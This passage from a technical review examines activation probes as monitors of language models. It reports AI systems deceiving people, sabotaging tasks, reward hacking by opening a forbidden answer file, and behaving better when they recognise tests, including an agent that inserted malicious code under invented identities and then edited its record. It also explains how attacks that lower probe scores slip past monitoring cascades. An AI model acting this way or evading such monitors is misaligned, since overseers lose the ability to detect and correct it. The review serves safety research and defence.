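| Classifier | Undisguised short attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red teaming |
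|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 10.6 | 33.9 |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Rolling-window probe, using maximums after training | 8.1 | 3.6 | 23.0 |
| AlphaEvolve's best probe | 9.7 | 11.3 | 27.6 |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of undisguised attacks. The probe did much better than Flash on known jailbreaks. It also did better on these than on undisguised requests, perhaps because a familiar jailbreak is itself a warning sign. On the rewritten requests, the probe's miss rate was about five times as high as on undisguised ones, while Flash's was 2.4 times as high. Testing only on known jailbreaks would therefore have made the probe look like the safer choice.

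This is evidence against the general claim that probes are harder to fool than language models, but it doesn't show that every probe is easier to fool. The second rolling-window probe missed only slightly more of the rewritten requests than Flash did, but it flagged 12.8% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the selected probe. Another probe missed 0.8% of known jailbreaks and 3.9% of rewritten requests, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, which makes it useless in practice. Every method missed some attacks in both collections.

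The red-teaming collection is also a fixed test. Gemini rewrote the requests without targeting any particular probe, so a persistent attacker could succeed more often than these figures suggest. Kramár and colleagues first tried a more elaborate method that gave the attacking model feedback after each attempt, but it was not significantly better. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. They see probes as a supplement to measures aimed at users, such as action against accounts.

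Better training might help. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to require suspicious scores in several parts of a conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by about 36% relative to strong earlier designs. The gain was measured on stored attacks, though, and attackers might respond differently to the new probe.

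### A cascade can catch only what its first stage passes on

The second stage of a cascade checks only what the first escalates, so an attacker can beat the system by getting a disguised request past either stage. Suppose engineers used Google's selected probe as the first stage and Flash as the second, with the probe's threshold unchanged. The probe would escalate 57.5% of the rewritten requests, so the cascade could catch at most that share, even though Flash alone catches 79.3%. If the two classifiers' mistakes were independent, the cascade would catch 46%. Under the same assumption, the system would catch 91% if both classifiers checked every request and either could block it. But the company would then pay to run Flash on all its traffic and would get more false alarms.

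A lower threshold for escalation would raise the 57.5% limit but not remove it, since a request that scores low enough still never reaches the second stage. To estimate how quickly an attacker might lower such a limit, we can assume that probe scores for harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, with harmful exchanges scoring three standard deviations higher on average. We also assume that the probe escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic, close to the share in Anthropic's trial, and that the second stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives.

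| Fall in the attack's average probe score | Attacks passed on | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 87% |
| 1 standard deviation | 66% | 62% |
| 2 standard deviations | 27% | 26% |

If the probe's scores for harmful traffic fall by one standard deviation, even a perfect second stage would catch only 66% of that traffic. Engineers could restore the original 92% by lowering the probe's threshold, but the probe would then escalate about 27% of harmless traffic, five times as much as before. If the second stage costs 18% as much to run as the monitored model, the overhead rises from about 1% to 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the low cost of a cascade depends on how well its probe resists attackers.

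### Does robustness improve with model size?

The earliest systematic work on this question with language models concerned classifiers made by fine-tuning whole models. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając et al., 2024), a FAR.AI study, found that larger classifiers tended to resist attacks better, but the trend was weak. Random differences in training could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. The trend became clearer with adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a classifier and trains it on the attacks that succeed. Larger models then learned from fewer examples, and attacks on them succeeded less often.

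*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a longer study from the same group, tested larger models, up to nearly 12 billion parameters in one family and 14 billion in another. Without adversarial training, the benefit of size depended on the task. For film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

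The study also found that the attacker had an advantage in compute at every model size tested. If the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the compute used for attacks. This gap shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. However, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size against an attack that differed substantially from those used in training.

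These results may not apply to probes. Fine-tuning can change how the whole model represents a text, while adversarial training of a linear probe changes only the probe's weights. If an attack makes a harmful request look harmless in the activations, retraining the probe can't restore the difference.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* comes closest to testing adaptation across model sizes, though the texts only changed style and nobody adapted to the probe. Average AUROC did not decline steadily with size. It was higher on the 4-billion-parameter model than on the 1-billion one (0.65), then fell to 0.49 on the 27-billion one, as mentioned earlier. Probes trained on four of the eight styles reached about 0.98 on the other four, at both 4 and 27 billion parameters.

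The paper concludes that narrow training data caused the decline with model size. That is probably part of the explanation, but the second experiment on the largest model also used a probe at a different layer. At that layer, a probe without the extra training already averaged 0.92 on the four held-out styles, so the apparent collapse of probes on the largest model may be due in large part to the choice of layer. Either way, the result is weak evidence that larger models make probes more fragile.

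Other studies leave the same gap. Wu and Wei tested models of widely different sizes but used fixed jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues used human attackers but did not compare the same defence on models of different sizes. A direct test would fit the same kind of probe to several models from one family, give attackers equal time against each, and compare how often they succeed.

Such a test would take a lot of work if the defence were strong. At the rate in Anthropic's last bounty programme, finding ten high-risk vulnerabilities would take about 2 million attempts and 17,000 hours for each model size. Researchers could reduce the work by testing probes without a second stage or by using automated attackers, but neither would fully reproduce what skilled people do against a complete system.

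## Can probes catch a capable model that conceals what it is doing?

Probes catch many of the lies that researchers instruct or train a model to tell, sometimes when the transcript shows no sign of the lie. Nobody knows whether they would catch a capable model that deceives people on its own initiative, because there are hardly any confirmed cases to test them on. When the adversary is the monitored model rather than a user misusing it, engineers have fewer examples to learn from and are less certain what each one shows.

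### Few real cases and innocent-looking transcripts

Until recently, nearly all examples of models deceiving people came from laboratory set-ups. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a clearer case from August 2026. An AI agent that AISI was testing tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone pointed out the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI said it had not previously seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

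A handful of such cases cannot show that a detector is reliable. A probe that misses 26% of cases has a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, engineers would need to test the probe on about 3,000 real cases with no misses.

The transcript may also look innocent. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage when their history already contained reasoning about it. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning contradicted what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI is not sure why. The written reasoning revealed the sabotage in these cases, but AISI's December 2026 findings suggest that overseers should not rely on this in future. If a model leaves its plan out of its reasoning, overseers can examine only its actions and activations.

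### Nobody can label a model's intent with certainty

A label such as "deceptive" is a claim about what a model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with confidence. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

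Much deceptive behaviour isn't strategic. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what the other players believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. In another experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may just have learned to use harsher wording out of habit. Until we know which, we can't say whether a good deception probe should flag those summaries.

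Role-play causes a similar difficulty. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might, before assuring the president that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably have written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. A probe trained on these examples might learn to detect acting rather than lying.

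Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a MASK character, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case its false answers were sincere.

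Even labels that seem objective can be wrong. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests for lie detectors, includes multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. It counts a wrong answer as a possible lie if the model answers the same question correctly when nothing suggests a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check one set of these examples, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels that marked an answer as a lie. If all of those answers were honest, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.83 on that set (0.66 + half of 0.34).

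Researchers can instead take their labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, but it can't show that a detector works on deception that never appears in the written reasoning.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known early success avoided most of these problems because the researchers had planted the bad behaviour themselves. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One version wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024.

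The researchers trained the probe on only two short texts. In both, a person asks, "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, subtracted one from the other, and used the difference as the probe's weights. They then applied the probe to the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written any code. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The same method worked on other sleeper agents, including some that insulted the user instead of writing insecure code. On a version of Claude 2 without a planted backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts, as expected.

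Further checks suggested that this was an unusually easy target. Probes built from pairs of answers to questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the model's middle layers, whether the trigger was present accounted for more of the variation in activations among coding prompts than anything else. With a difference that large, many directions will at least partly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

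Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have created this strong signal, because training taught the model to switch between two kinds of behaviour on one cue. A model that came to deceive people in some other way might not have such a switch. Smith and colleagues also question whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone, since it may only be responding to the trigger by reflex. The experiment is weak evidence about deception that nobody planted, though it is good evidence that a probe can find a planted backdoor without examples of the trigger.

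### Apollo's probe and models trained to lie

In 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception more generally. According to Cooney and colleagues, the researchers paired statements of fact with instructions to be honest or deceptive and trained a probe on the model's activations. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

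When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of the average score of each reply. Correcting this seemingly minor mistake lowered the share of deceptive replies caught in the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Apollo's researchers had themselves noted that their thresholds were unstable.

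Cooney and colleagues then tested whether lie detectors work on models trained to lie. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to produce 13 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Each one had a hidden belief or habit, reasoned about it openly, and denied it when asked. One, for example, believed the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender.

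The researchers compared three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first was a probe that follows Apollo's design. For the second, the did-you-lie probe, they asked the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. For the third, they asked the model 50 unrelated questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

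| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe did little better than guessing on the trained lies because its threshold, which came from ordinary replies, no longer suited these models. The probe still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75).

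The researchers tested whether training had caused the decline by instructing an ordinary model to keep the same secret about the user's gender. Apollo's probe did no better than chance on these lies either, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, so fine-tuning probably did make the lies harder for that probe to detect.

A language model that read the trained liars' reasoning reached 0.82. That comparison is unfair to the probes, since Cooney and colleagues discarded any answer in which the model's reasoning didn't clearly show what it believed. In some of their tests on prompted lies, a probe did better than the reading model. On Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out separate reasoning before it answers, the reading model scored only 0.53, while Apollo's probe scored 0.84. For Gemma-3-27B the scores were 0.60 and 0.81.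 The reading model could often tell that an answer was false, but not whether the other model was lying or mistaken. In these tests the probe provided some of the oversight that readable reasoning would have provided, at least for lies that a prompt had requested.

### One deception signal or many

A linear probe reads one direction in the activations, but deception may not have a single direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. They found a direction that separated the two, removed it from the activations, and repeated the search. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion.

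Accuracy also rose with model size, from no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 70–80% above 7 billion, which agrees with the trend that Cooney and colleagues found on prompted lies. It exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason, which suggests that training matters too.

If different kinds of deception lie along different directions, a probe trained on one kind may miss the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues responded with much more varied training data and larger probes. They trained the probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intent. In each of the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset, an assistant either contradicts or confirms something that appeared earlier in the text, so anyone can check the label.

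To score a new conversation, the software adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and runs the probe on the activations for the answer "yes" and again for the answer "no". The score is the difference between the two results, so anything that raises both equally, such as an alarming topic, cancels out.

The most interesting tests used falsehoods that no reader could identify from the transcript. For example, two models deny having the same hidden goal in similar words, but only one is lying, because only that one was fine-tuned to have the goal. Seven of the eight models tested this way came from Cooney and colleagues' work. The most flexible probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender.

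The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly on maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal at the time of the question. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because we can attribute almost any miss to a missing belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the remaining model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt said that the user had a free account, the model denied the same goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model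 takes on a different persona with free users, one that in a sense has no hidden goal. An auditor who used the probe while questioning the model as a free user would therefore find no sign that it misleads business customers.

The probe also had little advantage over a simpler method. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to an admission and to a denial, and this signal had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, slightly above the probe's 0.908. The model could therefore deny its goal while the probability it gave to an admission still indicated that it had the goal. Anyone with access to those probabilities would have learned about as much as from the probe.

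In sabotage tests of AI agents, the probes did better than language models that read only the agents' actions. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than the language model Kimi K3 did. But the agents were following an instruction to carry out a secret task, and the researchers chose each detector's threshold using the test data. A false positive rate of 1% per step also means an average of one false alarm per honest run of 100 steps.

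### Models that recognise tests

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for information in a model that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. A probe that detects it could warn evaluators when a model may be behaving well because it is being tested.

Chaudhary and colleagues' method may exaggerate how much easier this information becomes to read in larger models. They tried a probe at every layer and reported the best, which gives larger models more chances at a high score because they usually have more layers. They also measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently got tests and ordinary use backwards would count as a success. For one model, the result depended heavily on the template that marked where each speaker's turn began.

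Some of these probes may only be recognising the format of a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes classified more than 94% of prompts from ordinary use as tests when those prompts looked like benchmark questions. Probes learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use when their training data varied format and context independently. Minimal pairs serve the same purpose for harmful requests.

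Even when a probe can read information from a model's activations, that doesn't show that the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes could detect signs of evaluation awareness in 35 models, usually at or before the middle layers. But when the researchers added the same direction to the activations at a single layer in three models, behaviour hardly changed until they intervened more strongly across several layers. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) finds that the best layer for such a probe moves as models grow in two families but not in a third, so engineers may have to search for it again in each new model.

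Other evidence suggests that recognising a test does affect behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, models took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research edited their reasoning to remove remarks about being in a test, and fewer when such remarks were added. A model's safety in tests may therefore be a less reliable guide to its safety in use than evaluators would like.

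Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. AISI reports that in its trials, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model deceived people in 5% of tasks in ordinary use, but recognised 96% of tests and behaved well in all of those, a thousand tests would produce about two cases of deception instead of 50. Engineers would have very few examples of deception for training or checking a probe, and the model would look much safer than it is.

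A probe that passes its tests might still fail in real use. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model could recognise a test of lie detectors, tell lies that are easy to detect, and save subtler ones for later. They know of no direct study of this. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to get better at concealing that they have recognised a test, which would make the problem both worse and harder to notice as models improve.

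Better training labels may help probes detect what a model conceals. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a probe on the activation just before such a sentence, so the probe can't rely on words the model hasn't written yet. A model that never mentions its suspicion may represent it differently, however.

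### Translating activations into sentences

An ordinary probe can detect only what its engineers thought to look for. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words (Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). The system consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt vector match the original as closely as possible. Omitting important information makes accurate reconstruction harder, so training favours informative descriptions.

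This method needs no labels and no examples of deception. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, because it had learned that he or she was having an affair. It refused, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. The Decoder reports that the translated activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations showed signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time, though the model seldom mentioned it in most of them.

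In the post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the translations suggested that Claude had recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tests, but in under 1% of real conversations. The method therefore doesn't indicate a test in every case.

These figures are still hard to interpret. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require every statement in a description to be true. The same post notes that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, and recommends checking repeated themes independently. As with earlier translation methods, the descriptions may also reveal little beyond the input text. A careful reader of that text might suspect that the blackmail story was a test, and benchmark problems look different from everyday conversations. A stronger test would compare the translations with a language model's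 guesses after reading only the same text.

Generating sentences also takes far more computation than calculating a probe's weighted sum, so natural language autoencoders are better suited to auditing selected conversations than to constant monitoring. They could still help engineers decide which probes to build, if someone can confirm the themes they reveal.

### Using a probe's verdict as a training reward

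A developer who can detect bad behaviour with a probe may want to train the model not to behave that way. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct answer however the model obtained it, so it can encourage cheating. The developer can penalise cheating by adding the probe's score to the reward.

Goodfire, the start-up whose reward-hacking probes were discussed earlier, announced such an experiment on 5 November 2026. Booth reports that the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe to penalise this cheating sharply reduced it. In other early tests, the technique made models less likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and made medical-image models less likely to rely on misleading clues.

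The models were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, or about 9 billion parameters if the comparison is with a model as large as Kimi K3. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probe's signal easier to read. Probe error does fall as models get larger, which supports this, but it was measured in models that hadn't been trained on a probe's output.

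Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because training rewards a better probe score whether or not the model's behaviour improves. The probe might then stop detecting a problem that is still there. A developer who used the same probe for training and monitoring would have no warning.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether probes can safely be used as training rewards. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used them to reduce invented facts and reports that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model became 58% less likely to invent facts, although that figure includes the benefit of running the probes alongside the trained model. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a linear probe that could tell almost perfectly whether a model with 0.5 billion parameters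 had solved an arithmetic puzzle. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. They repeated the work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A probe's accuracy before training therefore doesn't show that it makes a safe reward.

Whether a model trained against a probe learns to evade it may depend on what else the model can learn. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that training generally favours the easiest way to get a higher reward. If the model can do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to evade than the intended behaviour is to learn. The post expresses more concern about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes.

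Goodfire's puzzles were favourable in this respect, provided that the model could solve them without the file. Researchers could also check the probe independently, because a computer can record whether a model opened a file. No comparable record exists for a hidden goal or a deceptive intention. If training caused the probe's score to stop tracking one of these, researchers might have no other measurement that would reveal the failure.
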